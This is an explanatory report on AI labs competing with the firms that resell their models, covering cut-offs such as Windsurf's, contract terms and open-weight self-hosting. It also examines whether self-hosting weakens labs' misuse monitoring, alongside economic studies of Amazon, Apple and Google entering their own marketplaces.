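# When AI labs compete with their customers: the move to self-hosted models and what it does to safety monitoring

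## What does it mean for an AI lab to enter the application layer?

Frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models to other software companies, which build products on them for uses such as coding, legal work or design. Those products form the application layer, and any company that sells one is an application firm, whoever trained the underlying model. The labs now sell applications too, so a lab can supply a firm and also compete with it for the same users.

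This overlap matters for AI safety because a lab that runs a model on its own computers receives its customers' requests and can check them for signs of misuse. When a firm downloads a different model and runs it in-house, no lab receives those requests. If competition from the labs pushes firms to do this, the labs will see less of how people use AI.

### The path of one request

Take a programmer who uses Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant built into it, and asks the assistant why a test keeps failing. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build in the first days of December, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. Cursor's documentation still uses the older name.)

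The editor sends the question and relevant pieces of code to Cursor's servers, where Cursor assembles the prompt, the full text the model will receive. Cursor then sends the prompt to the company whose model the programmer has picked, say Anthropic, through an API, the paid interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model run by someone else. Anthropic's model produces an answer, which returns by the same route. Some programmers have their own account with a lab and enter its API key in the editor, but Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that even then "your requests will still go through our backend".

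The programmer pays Cursor, which pays the lab. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists an individual plan at $30 a month that includes a weekly allowance for Cursor's own models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google cost extra, at the lab's list price per million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a request with a 100,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token answer would cost 50 cents before any discount for repeated text. Business customers also pay Cursor $0.25 per million tokens for search, routing and processing, which would add less than three cents. The same request to Composer 2.5, one of Cursor's own models, would cost about six cents once the allowance is used up, with no added fee.

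On the Claude request, about 95% of the business customer's payment is the lab's list price. How much of it the lab receives depends on private contracts. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, for example, describes the company's agreement with Cursor as custom. Even so, an application firm might want a model of its own because the lab's charge is the largest cost in the product and the firm has little control over it.

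The text also passes through companies that do not appear on the bill. Amazon's cloud division hosts most of Cursor's servers, and Cursor lists it as a company that sees and stores code data. Cloudflare, which relays some of the traffic, also sees code data. The lab sees the prompt that Cursor has built. How long each company keeps the data depends on settings and contracts. If the programmer turns on Cursor's Privacy Mode, the model suppliers work under zero data retention, which means they do not store requests and outputs after processing them. However, suppliers may still run automated classifiers on the traffic and store a conversation that sets one off. Another exception is that Anthropic, by default, keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days when they involve its most capable models, which are named in its *Covered Models*.

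With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store prompts, code and the programmer's actions in the editor, and may train its own models on them. The lab that made the underlying model receives the prompts but only limited data about what the programmer did. An application firm can therefore hold a fuller record of how people use a model than the lab does.

### Platform owners and complementors

Economists describe this kind of relationship with terms they developed for older businesses such as app stores and online marketplaces. A platform owner, Anthropic in the example, is a company whose product other firms build on or sell through. A complementor is a firm whose product works with a platform and adds to its value. Cursor is a complementor because its editor makes Claude more useful to programmers and every request they send to Claude brings Anthropic revenue.

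Platform-owner entry occurs when a platform's owner launches a product that competes with its complementors, the firms that build on the platform. Anthropic did this when it launched its own coding tool, Claude Code. A lab can also hurt an application firm by improving its general model until users no longer need the firm's product, but that is ordinary progress in the platform and does not count as entry.

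Entering the application layer changes a lab's incentives. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) traces the conflict of interest to the lab providing an input that its customers rely on while using the same input to compete with them. The lab may then gain by giving rivals worse access than it gives its own product, or by refusing them access altogether. The conflict exists from the day the competing product goes on sale, whether or not the lab acts on it.

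Vertical integration means that one company owns successive stages of production, in this case the training of a model and the product built on it. Platform-owner entry, in which a lab builds its own application, is one form. A lab can also buy an application firm or be bought by one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Databricks, a data software company that bought the model developer MosaicML. The paper notes that common ownership can make the two stages work better together, but can also commit the product to the owner's model when a rival's would suit it better.

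Cursor itself is now an example of integration by purchase, since SpaceX bought the editor after absorbing xAI, the developer of the Grok models. When it announced the sale, Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. The combined company trains models in competition with Anthropic and OpenAI while it continues to resell theirs.

That is possible because of multi-homing, which means serving or using several platforms or model suppliers at once. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, found in Cursor's security documentation that the company was already calling the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in May 2025, depending on what the user chose. Labs also multi-home, by selling the same model through several cloud companies. Multi-homing lets an application firm leave a lab partially. Cursor could move half of its requests away from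 Anthropic without ending any contract, and outsiders might not notice.

### Open weights, open source and self-hosting

A trained model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run, subject to its licence. Xu and colleagues treat openness as a matter of degree, ranging from a closed API with documentation and adaptation tools to weights that a firm can modify directly.

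People often call open-weight models "open source", but under the usual definition of that term, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, an AI model must also come with what Mozilla calls the data recipe, roughly an account of what went into the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with that recipe. A firm that downloads such a model can run and adjust it, but can't rebuild it from scratch and has no full record of its training data.

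A firm self-hosts when it runs a model on computers that it owns, or rents and controls, so that no model supplier receives the requests. Open weights make this possible, but a firm can also use an open-weight model without self-hosting. The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also runs them in its cloud for paying customers. Firms that use that service still send every request to the model's developer.

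Third-party hosts, which run open-weight models and sell access to them, are a middle option. Cursor lists three such hosts, Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks, among the companies that run models for it. Willison noted that Fireworks was also hosting Cursor's custom models in May 2025. So a firm can control a model's weights and still have another company run the model.

### Four ways to run a model

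An application firm thus has four main arrangements to choose from.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can change or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own API | The lab | The lab, for one customer or for all of them |
| The lab's model, resold by a cloud company | The cloud company, or the lab behind the cloud company's service | The lab, and the cloud company on its own platform |
| An open-weight model at a third-party host | The host | The host, on its own service, though the firm can take the same weights elsewhere |
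| An open-weight model run by the firm itself | The firm | The firm, since the developer cannot recall a downloaded copy |

A lab can withdraw models served through its own API from one customer or from all of them. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Cursor. A government can also force a lab to withdraw models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that on 12 June the company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all its customers. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to cut off everyone to be sure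 of complying. Its other models stayed available, and by November it again listed Fable 5 as generally available.

Anthropic's rules for its Covered Models, including the 30-day retention of prompts and outputs, still apply when a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The location of the stored records is negotiable, however. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a service that would keep them in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, while Anthropic kept its power over the model. Anthropic planned to introduce the service, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026.

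A firm that uses an open-weights model depends much less on the developer, though it still needs the developer for new versions, and the licence may limit what the firm can do with the current one. A third-party host can retire a model or replace it with a newer version, which is merely an inconvenience if other hosts offer the same weights. A firm that runs the model itself avoids that risk but has to keep the model running. If it rents its computers, their owner could still end the lease.

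One product can offer several of these arrangements. Zed, another code editor, lets users choose between models that Zed supplies, their own account with a lab, and a model on their own machine or server. Zed's *AI Privacy* explains who handles requests in each case. Requests to a local model go to the user's own server, where the user sets the rules. The document also warns that switching to a personal API key does not avoid Anthropic's 30-day retention, because Anthropic still runs the model even though the user now pays it directly.

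### From competition to lost oversight

The concern that competition from the labs could weaken safety oversight depends on a sequence of five claims, and a firm can stop at any point in that sequence.

1. Entry creates distrust. A lab launches a competing product, and its customers begin to fear that it will cut them off or favour its own application. Some will judge the risk small, perhaps because the lab is after different buyers.
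2. Distrust causes departure. The firm moves some or all of its requests away from that lab. A wary firm may still stay, because its users want that lab's model or because it has spent years adapting its product to it.
3. Departure leads to open weights. The firm replaces the lab's model with one that anyone can download. It could instead change labs, and a firm that goes from Anthropic to OpenAI has left a competitor without leaving the closed models. It could also train a model of its own.
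4. Open weights lead to self-hosting. The firm runs the new model on machines it controls. Paying a third-party host is the alternative, and it spares the firm the work of running the model.
5. Self-hosting removes oversight. Nobody outside the firm sees the requests any longer, and nobody inside it takes over the checking that the lab used to do. A firm can, however, monitor its own users.

Because the claims depend on one another, the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single claim. For illustration, if each of the five steps held for 80% of the firms that reached it, about a third of the firms would reach the end. If each step held for half, only one in 32 would.

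Firms can also self-host for reasons unrelated to competition from the labs. A bank might run its own model because its data is confidential, and a start-up might choose open weights because they are cheap. Sometimes the lab initiates the split, as OpenAI did when it gave notice to Cursor. The number of firms that self-host therefore cannot establish why they switched. Whether firms are moving, whether competition from the labs is the reason, and whether the move reduces safety oversight are separate questions that need separate evidence.

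## Where do labs compete with their own customers?

Labs first competed with their customers in programming and have since moved into legal work, finance and design. When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, many programmers were already using its models through Cursor, which Brookings describes as one of Anthropic's best customers. Brookings cites an estimate from the research firm CB Insights that by March 2026 Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held over 70% of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares.

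In February 2026 Anthropic released plugins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, that automate routine document tasks for lawyers and financial staff. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialised services to both professions, fell after the announcement. Brookings thought the sell-off was probably an overreaction, because most law firms and financial companies will still want an outside vendor to check software they use for important decisions. *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (Drecksler, 2026), a summary of reporting by the news site The Information, names the legal start-up Harvey and the finance start-up Rogo as smaller firms that are also exposed.

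Claude Design followed in April 2026. It competes with Figma, which makes software for laying out apps and websites. By August, Anthropic was also competing directly with the core features of the design company Canva, according to another report by The Information, relayed by 龙 in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*.

OpenAI updated its coding tool, Codex, in early February 2026 and soon afterwards released Frontier, a platform on which companies build and supervise AI programs that automate office tasks. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Financial Services and ChatGPT Sites, which builds and publishes websites. Google sells Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity to programmers, and a set of business applications called Gemini Enterprise. Cursor still resells models from all three labs, so they are both its suppliers and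 its competitors. It resells OpenAI's models under the agreement announced on 2 December 2026.

| Lab's product | Date | Firms with competing products |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Launched February 2025 | Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf |
| Claude Cowork plugins (Anthropic) | Launched February 2026 | Thomson Reuters, RELX, Harvey, Rogo |
| Claude Design (Anthropic) | Launched April 2026 | Figma, Canva |
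| Codex (OpenAI) | Updated February 2026 | Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf |
| Frontier (OpenAI) | Launched February 2026 | Sellers of workflow automation |
| Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity (Google) | On sale by March 2026 | Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf |

### Figma and Claude Design

Figma, an Anthropic partner, was due to take part in the launch of Claude Design. Drecksler says it dropped out after learning that the tool would compete with its own product. The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reported in June 2026 that customers increasingly feared Anthropic's power and its competing apps.

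Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, then said at an industry event that Anthropic had not always been honest with its partners. *Партнер сегодня — конкурент завтра. Кремниевая долина решила прекратить фокусы Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report for this. Sarah Sachs, who leads AI work at the note-taking company Notion, said at the same event that the industry had drawn its own conclusions and that some companies may have trusted Anthropic too much.

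Antipov reports Anthropic's replies to complaints about data and about its warnings on open-weight models, but no reply to Field. Anthropic could fairly point out that its standard contract contains no promise to stay out of a customer's market or to warn the customer before entering it. Figma may have had a separate partnership agreement with different terms.

Neither Drecksler nor Antipov reports that Figma lost access to Claude, or that Anthropic used Figma's data to build the product. Field complained about a lack of candour. The episode is decent evidence that a launch can create distrust even when the customer keeps access to the model, although it relies on second-hand accounts of remarks by executives with a commercial interest in the dispute.

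### Why labs sell applications

Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued in January 2026 that labs "need application-layer revenue to justify the capital expenditure", an explanation Brookings adopts. In his account, models from different labs are becoming more alike and rivals quickly copy any advance, so customers can choose on price. This pushes the price of model access down towards the cost of running the model. Labs still have to pay for training and data centres, so they need to sell something with a higher margin. Sasan Goodarzi, chief executive of the financial software company Intuit, already calls large language models commodities.

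Large capital expenditure explains why labs want more revenue, but not why that revenue has to come from applications. J.P. Morgan estimated that investors would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products to earn a 10% return on a projected $5 trillion of infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure that 龙 cites. Four such quarters would come to $46 billion, or about 7% of what J.P. Morgan estimated the whole industry would need.

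The argument depends on model access being a low-margin business, and the reported figures don't show that it is. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $787 million to $11.5 billion in a year, and it made an adjusted operating profit. 龙 describes API sales as still a core source of revenue for both Anthropic and OpenAI, worth billions of dollars. The labs also charge far more than the cheapest supplier. The example request in the previous section cost about 50 cents on Claude Opus 5.5 and six cents on Cursor's own model. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that three labs held almost 90% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025. So few sellers can often keep prices above cost, even if their models are identical.

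Applications seem to bring in a lot of money. Forkast attributes roughly $8 billion of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue to Claude Code, which would be about 70% of the total. That figure is unconfirmed and measures revenue, not profit. In early 2026 Claude Code was a cheap way for heavy users to buy the model. A programmer quoted by VentureBeat reckoned that a month's use on a subscription costing up to $200 could easily have cost over $1,000 through the API. Anthropic has since moved towards charging by usage, which Drecksler says has raised customers' bills and led firms such as Uber to cap employees' use.

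Keeping users may be a better reason for a lab to want the application. The lab's list price already makes up about 95% of what a business pays Cursor for the example request, so winning that business over to Claude Code at the same price per token would gain Anthropic only the remaining 5%. But a Cursor user can switch to a rival's model from a menu, and Cursor has a strong incentive to steer users towards its own cheaper model. A programmer who works in Claude Code is much less likely to stop using Claude. If this is right, labs sell applications to prevent model access from becoming a commodity, and they would want to do so even while selling model access was still profitable.

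Anthropic has also given a technical reason for keeping control of the product. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said in January 2026 that unauthorised outside tools running on Claude subscriptions introduced bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not properly diagnose. VentureBeat notes that users often blame the model when such a tool fails.

### What the contracts forbid

A ban on training rival models affects other AI developers, but a ban on rival applications could affect almost any customer, since the lab may later launch a product like the customer's. The three labs' standard terms differ on this.

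Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a customer use Claude to power products for its own users, but forbid it to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". The ban includes training a competing model but is not limited to that. Read literally, it covers Cursor's editor, which competes with Claude Code, although Anthropic still supplies Cursor with Claude. Brookings concludes that Anthropic could treat any coding, legal or finance app as a breach. A customer accused of a breach could answer that the contract expressly allows it to build products on Claude.

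Anthropic had the same clause in its commercial terms before Claude Code existed, so it did not write the clause to protect that product. But the clause covers more firms each time Anthropic launches an application, even if its wording doesn't change.

The other two labs use narrower language. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such terms, reports that a new version took effect on 1 January 2026, and in March 2026 Brookings still described the restriction as one on models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* likewise forbid customers to "develop models that compete with the Services". Neither clause mentions applications, so Brookings goes too far when it writes that every major provider has an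 explicit policy of this kind against competing app developers. Google (2021) also had customers of its APIs acknowledge that it "may develop products or services that may compete" with theirs.

A lab's ban on building rival models can still restrict an application firm that tries to depend less on the lab. Cursor and Harvey, for example, have both begun training their own models, and these bans limit their use of the labs' outputs to train them.

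For a firm whose whole product runs on Claude, the terms on termination, suspension and liability may be more dangerous than the competition clause. Anthropic can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can also suspend access, with no fixed notice period, if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the restrictions. It accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, and for most other claims it excludes lost profits and caps damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave customers more protection. OpenAI could end it early only if the customer failed to fix a serious breach, the customer became insolvent or closed, or the service faced an infringement claim that OpenAI had no practical way to resolve. OpenAI could also decline to renew, or suspend access for a breach.

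### Losing access to the model

A lab could harm a customer it competes with by withdrawing the model, supplying it later or in a worse form, or learning from the customer's data. Withdrawal is the best documented of these, because customers notice it at once and usually complain in public.

Windsurf, a code editor similar to Cursor, was the first prominent case. On 3 June 2025, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.x models with less than five days' notice (Blumberg, 2025, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models*). News had recently leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Brookings dates the cut-off to April, which is too early.

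Anthropic first said it had cut Windsurf's access to Claude because it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", as quoted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed that the main reason was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also cited a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity.

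Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) noted that nobody had confirmed the purchase at that point and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent. The deal later fell through. Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and the rest of the company merged with the coding firm Cognition. Anthropic restored direct access for Windsurf's paying users some weeks after the cut-off. In the meantime, Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from third-party providers, let users enter their own Anthropic keys, and offered another lab's closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a substitute, cutting its price by a quarter.

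On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Its spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code before GPT-5's launch, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts, including some about self-harm. OpenAI defended this as standard industry practice and noted that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*).

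xAI lost access in January 2026. Its engineers had been using Claude through Cursor, months before SpaceX bought the editor. The journalist Kylie Robison published a staff memo by the xAI co-founder Tony Wu, who wrote that Cursor had described the block as a new Anthropic policy towards "all its major competitors". Anthropic's reason is less certain here, since the explanation came through Cursor and Wu. VentureBeat links the block to the competing-product clause. Wu expected the loss to hurt productivity but also to push xAI to build its own coding product and models, as Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* reported.

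Later reporting strengthened Anthropic's case. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, xAI had spent months training its coding models on Claude's outputs, and its engineers continued after the block through personal accounts and an intermediary service.

OpenAI gave a similar reason when it moved to withdraw its models from Cursor in August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. It cited Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken OpenAI's terms, and a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company. The State of AI reports that a few hours later Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor. Anthropic was by then supplying a coding product owned by a rival lab, which seems inconsistent with its treatment of Windsurf.

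All four cases involved a rival lab, or an application firm that a rival lab had bought or seemed about to buy. None involved a lab cutting off an independent firm simply because the firm's application competed with its own. Cursor kept its access to Claude throughout, though it was one of Claude Code's main competitors. Windsurf is the most worrying precedent for an ordinary application firm, because it lost access over a takeover that never happened.

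The damage from a cut-off depends on whether another model is good enough to replace the lost one. If models really are commodities, a customer can move to another lab, as Brookings observes, unless all the labs enforce similar restrictions. A cut-off is most dangerous when one lab's model is clearly better than the rest, but that lab can also charge a good price for its model and has less need to sell its own applications.

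### Worse or later access

A coding firm can also miss out on newer models while it still has a contract. When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, it said it would keep supplying existing models until the contract ended but would not provide future ones. Blumberg reports that Windsurf expected direct access to Claude 4 but never got it. In both cases, the lab was worried about a rival lab behind the firm.

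There is also one documented case of a lab making its answers worse without telling users. Antipov reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, gave poorer answers to some questions about AI development. Anthropic later apologised and made the restriction visible, though it still refuses requests it considers dangerous. The restriction depended on the subject of the question, and Antipov does not describe it as aimed at particular customers, but it could still hamper an application firm trying to train its own model. It also showed customers that a lab could degrade its service without their knowledge.

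Pricing can also put competitors at a disadvantage. Some independent coding tools, such as OpenCode, had disguised their requests as coming from Claude Code so that users could run them on a flat-rate Claude subscription. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026, when Shihipar gave his technical explanation. Anthropic had good reason to stop the disguise, but after the block a heavy user could get Claude at a flat rate in Anthropic's own tool and only at metered prices in a competing one. The move to usage-based charging has probably narrowed that gap. OpenCode's creator announced that OpenCode would work with OpenAI instead, to let Codex subscribers use their subscriptions in OpenCode.

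The larger fear is that labs will reserve their best models for their own applications. 龙 reports that some investors have warned developers of this, and that the labs have other reasons to restrict access. The US government has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages, starting with individually approved customers. The labs may also weaken a public model at tasks such as hacking, as Anthropic did with Fable, and they don't have to apply the same limits in their own products. A safety restriction could therefore give a lab's application an advantage even if nobody intended it to, and a customer would find it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or competition.

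No lab has yet announced that it will keep its best general model for its own applications, though some people fear that one will. Doing so would cost the lab API revenue, and 龙 expects that Anthropic would face a large antitrust investigation if it tried. Brookings favours a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but doubts that Congress will pass one.

### Learning from customers' data

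An application firm's requests can reveal much about its product, including its instructions to the model and the tasks its users find most useful. Antipov reports that some customers fear Anthropic will use this information to improve its models and build competing products. The fear grew when Anthropic applied its 30-day retention rule to Fable 5. Anthropic replied that its employees cannot browse the stored conversations and that it does not train new models on them.

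The contracts support that answer. Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", and it must treat prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement similarly barred it from using customer content to develop or improve its services unless the customer agreed. A lab that copied a product from its customer's prompts would break these terms. Neither Antipov nor 龙 describes a case of a lab doing so.

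Labs can also learn from customers less directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserve the right to use any feedback customers give about their services. If a design company explains why Claude handles page layouts badly, Anthropic learns something useful about how to build a design tool. The labs also know how much each customer spends, and it is less clear that their promises about prompts and outputs cover that. A lab can see that spending by coding firms is rising quickly without reading any prompts. Both the customer and the lab would struggle to prove whether feedback or spending data had influenced a launch.

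In the documented cases of one company learning from another's data in this market, users of a model learned from the lab that supplied it, rather than the reverse. xAI's use of Claude is one case. In February 2026, Anthropic also accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, Fortune (2026) reported.

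## What happened when Amazon, Apple and Google competed with firms on their platforms?

Claude Code is less than two years old, and most of the labs' other applications are even newer. Amazon, Apple and Google have competed with firms on their platforms for much longer, and economists have measured how those firms responded. Their findings mainly concern the first two claims in the chain, that entry creates distrust and that distrust drives firms away. The findings conflict, with competing firms cutting back after some launches and putting more work into their products after others.

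### Measuring the effect of a launch

Suppose Apple launches a note-taking app, and other developers then release fewer note-taking apps. The launch may have deterred them, but interest in note-taking apps may have been falling anyway. To separate the two explanations, most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among affected firms with the change among similar, unaffected firms over the same period.

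In this invented example, Apple launches its app on the App Store and nothing comparable happens on Google Play.

| New note-taking apps per month | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Google Play | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Estimated effect of the launch | | | −10 |

After the launch, the number of new apps a month fell from 60 to 45 in the App Store and from 50 to 45 on Google Play. Since Google Play's number fell by five without any launch, the method attributes only ten of the App Store's fall of 15 to Apple. Without the launch, the App Store would have had about 55 new apps a month, so the estimated fall is 18%. Comparing the two stores only after the launch would show no effect, and looking only at the App Store would attribute the whole fall of 15 to Apple.

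The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the launch, though they can start at different levels. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. The estimate will also be wrong if the launch affects the comparison group. If some developers gave up on both versions of their app because of Apple, the Google Play figure would fall too, and the method would understate the damage.

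### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon sells goods itself and lets other sellers list theirs on its site. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers were offering in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3%.

Amazon favoured products with higher sales and better reviews. The odds that it would start selling a product were 25% higher if the product's average rating was above four stars than if it had no rating. Amazon was also more likely to enter where there were more competing sellers, and doubling their number raised the odds by 22%. It was less likely to enter where sellers had to answer many customer questions, which Zhu and Liu treated as a sign that a product takes effort to sell.

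Zhu and Liu contrast this with earlier field research, which found that Intel tries to avoid competing with firms that build devices around its processors. Those firms have to invest heavily in products that depend on Intel, and might not if they expected Intel to take the market. Third-party sellers on Amazon usually invest much less, so Amazon has less reason to reassure them. Anthropic's move into programming, where Cursor was already one of its best customers, looks more like Amazon's behaviour than Intel's.

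Zhu and Liu paired products that Amazon started selling with similar products that it didn't. Amazon's entry benefited shoppers, who paid about the same price but saved an average of $1.84 on shipping. The products also sold more, with sales ranks 57% lower (the best-selling product has rank one). By the second check, the original sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them, although more than 40% of sellers in both groups had stopped.

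Zhu and Liu then used difference-in-differences to compare 954 affected sellers with 1,527 unaffected ones. The affected sellers cut the number of products they listed on Amazon by 24.1% relative to the others. They also became slightly less likely to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery service for the products they kept. This is surprising because Amazon was somewhat less likely to start selling products that used the service, so a seller who wanted only to keep Amazon out had a reason to use it more. Zhu and Liu suggest that affected sellers may have been reluctant to develop closer ties with Amazon.

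This is fairly good evidence that when a platform competes with a firm on one product, the firm can become wary of using the platform for its other products too. The main weakness is that Zhu and Liu observed sellers on only two dates, so they could not check whether the affected sellers were already shrinking relative to the others. They also matched products rather than sellers, so the sellers they compared may have been of quite different kinds.

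### Google Photos

Google released Google Photos, an app for storing, sorting and editing pictures, on 28 May 2015. It had not announced the app in advance and had rarely competed with Android developers before, so most of them probably had not prepared for it. Within five months the app reportedly had 100 million monthly users.

*Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2018) compared photography apps with apps in other categories, using a random sample of 6,620 Android apps. Relative to the other apps, photography apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update, meaning one that added new features, functions or content.

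In a 2016 draft of the study, Foerderer and colleagues considered two explanations. Developers might have been racing to keep up with Google, or the publicity around Google Photos might have drawn people to photography apps in general, giving other developers more users and more feedback. Their analysis favoured the second, which they call attention spillover.

The draft covers only three months on either side of the launch, which is long enough to show a burst of activity but too short to show whether developers gave up a year later. It also covers only one launch, so it is hard to rule out some other change that summer that affected photography apps in particular.

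### The threat of entry

Firms may respond before a platform owner launches a competing product. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied this using the rivalry between Apple and Google. They identified 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple competed with developers on its own phones. Google entered the same area on Android in 84% of them, usually after Apple. An Android developer who saw Apple launch an app could therefore reasonably expect Google to follow.

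Wen and Zhu examined three such launches, covering flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, which locks a device to a single app. They compared the threatened Android apps with apps from unaffected developers in the same category. Innovation on the threatened apps fell by 5.1% and their prices rose by 1.8%, or about five cents on a $3 app. The developers shifted their effort elsewhere, updating their other apps 4% more and releasing between 3% and 10% more new apps.

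Those changes were small, and the developers stayed on Android. Wen and Zhu also point out that many apps already offered similar features, so some of the lost work may have been wasteful.

Developers with popular apps responded differently, increasing innovation by 7.8% on the threatened apps and by 15% on their others. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, reasoning that a developer with many users would be a strong competitor if Google stayed out and an attractive purchase if it entered. Cursor's history fits that reasoning fairly well, though one company's choices can't establish a pattern. It had a large user base when Claude Code launched, began training its own models, and sold itself to SpaceX.

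### Apple and Google compared

Mark Jamison, an economist at the University of Florida, and his co-authors Tecza and Wang studied launches by Apple and Google across many kinds of app in *Effects of Platforms' Entry into Own Marketplace* (2023). They found that after Apple launched an app in a category, other developers' apps in that category had more downloads and updates, and more new apps appeared. Google's launches made no clear difference to downloads and may have slightly reduced the number of people using rival apps.

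They reasoned that if attention spillover were the main cause, it should have helped developers on both platforms. It did not, so attention alone cannot explain their results. They also found little sign that Google was suppressing its rivals, since developers kept releasing new Android apps. They thought it more likely that some users had switched to Google's apps.

This study counted every app in a category as affected, which is a weakness because a category could include both a weather app and a newspaper's app, and nobody would use one in place of the other. The newer *Choosing Product Space* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) instead sorts apps into smaller clusters by similarity. It covers over 400,000 apps, according to Jamison's *What Makes an App Succeed?* (2026). The contrast between the companies remained, with Apple's entry into a cluster raising the sales of other developers' apps and Google's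 entry reducing them.

### Apple's 22 launches

Developers call it "Sherlocking" when Apple copies their product, after Apple's search tool Sherlock, which took over the functions of an independent app called Watson. *Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) studies 22 cases between September 2016 and April 2021. Ten were separate apps, such as Translate and Measure, which users could choose to install. The other twelve were features built into the iPhone's operating system, such as additions to Notes and Camera, which users received automatically and could not remove.

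Leyden used a language model to turn each app's description into a list of numbers and counted an app as a competitor if its list was close enough to the one for Apple's product. Leyden then compared these competitors with similar apps on Google Play, following both groups for nine months before and after each launch.

New competition fell, with roughly 22% fewer new apps than there would otherwise have been. Allowing for sampling error, the fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. The 22% figure comes from an estimated effect of −0.2487 on the logarithm of the number of new apps, since e^−0.2487 is about 0.78.

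Leyden found no detectable change in the number of apps leaving the store, but the margin of error covers anything from a 12% fall to a 17% rise. The effect also varied across markets, with departures rising significantly in 27% of them and falling significantly in 32%. Developers can easily leave an app in the store, so staying is weak evidence of commitment. But they also updated their apps about as often as before, which suggests that most had not given up.

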